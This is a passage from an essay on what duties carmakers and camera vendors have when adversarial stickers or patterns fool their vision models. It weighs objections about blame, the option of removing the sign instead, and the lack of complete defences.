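The comparison is crude because it counts every miss equally. An attacker can pick the most dangerous junction, while the extra misses caused by retraining would mostly occur at ordinary ones. But a carmaker that declines to retrain its model because of those extra misses has a serious argument, provided it has measured them. It should then look for a defense that doesn't cause them, such as checking the camera's reading against a map.

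The fourth premise is true of a pedestrian or a passenger in a driverless taxi. It is only partly true of somebody driving an assisted car, who can watch for signs, and of the camera's owner, who could fit a door sensor. Neither is likely to take these precautions without knowing about the problem, so a vendor that can't lower the risk should at least tell these drivers and owners about it.

The argument does not support a duty to pay finders, because it concerns the people at risk, who gain nothing directly from a reward. A vendor may still have good practical reasons to pay, since rewards attract reports, and it should pay if it has promised to.

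### Whoever alters the sign is to blame

More than one person can have a duty to prevent the same harm. Someone who tampers with a stop sign commits a crime and bears most of the blame for a resulting crash, but the carmaker can still have a duty to prevent it. Likewise, a landlord who knows that the front door no longer locks ought to repair it, even though a burglar would be to blame for a burglary. The European Union applies a similar principle to compensation and does not reduce a manufacturer's liability because of what a third party did.

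The objection is stronger before the carmaker receives a report, because nobody can reasonably expect a carmaker to anticipate every pattern someone might compute. It is also right that the carmaker shares responsibility with the road authority, which ought to clean the sign.

Once the vendor knows about the attack, its duties to receive, assess, reduce and inform all survive this objection.

### An attacker could simply remove the sign

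Anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove the sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every driver. If the people who would have used stickers to fool cars remove signs instead, the carmaker's new vision model protects nobody.

Stickers have some advantages for an attacker over removing the sign. Someone is likely to report a missing sign to the road authority, but people may take stickers for graffiti and leave them alone for months. Stickers can also target one make of car while other traffic stops as usual. The vendor should therefore concentrate on the risk that stickers add, and prefer measures that work against both stickers and sign removal. For example, a car whose map records a stop sign at the junction can cope with either.

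The objection is less convincing for the home camera. A burglar could cover the lens or cut the power, but a well-designed system can warn its owner that the picture has gone dark or the connection has dropped. The patterned jacket would trigger neither warning, because everything appears to be working.

Vendors still have a duty to receive and assess reports of these attacks, because they cannot know whether an attack adds any risk until they have looked. Their duty to reduce the risk applies only to the extent that the attack adds to it, which may be very little for a hidden stop sign and quite a lot for the camera. The duty to inform users is limited in the same way. Drivers already know that signs go missing, but few camera owners would suspect that a jacket could defeat the camera.

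### No complete defence exists

This objection is correct about the models, so vendors could not meet a duty to eliminate the error. But the moral argument only obliges them to lower the risk, and people accept partial protection elsewhere on the road, such as seat belts, which don't save everyone. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require a perfect defence either.

A partial defence such as retraining is worthless if an attacker can compute a new pattern in an afternoon, and the vendor should then spend the money elsewhere.

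This objection doesn't affect the duties to receive and assess reports. The duty to inform users becomes more important, because they can't count on a later update to protect them. The vendor must still reduce the risk, but may have to do so by changing the product around the model. For example, asking the driver to confirm a much higher speed limit works even against patterns nobody has computed yet.
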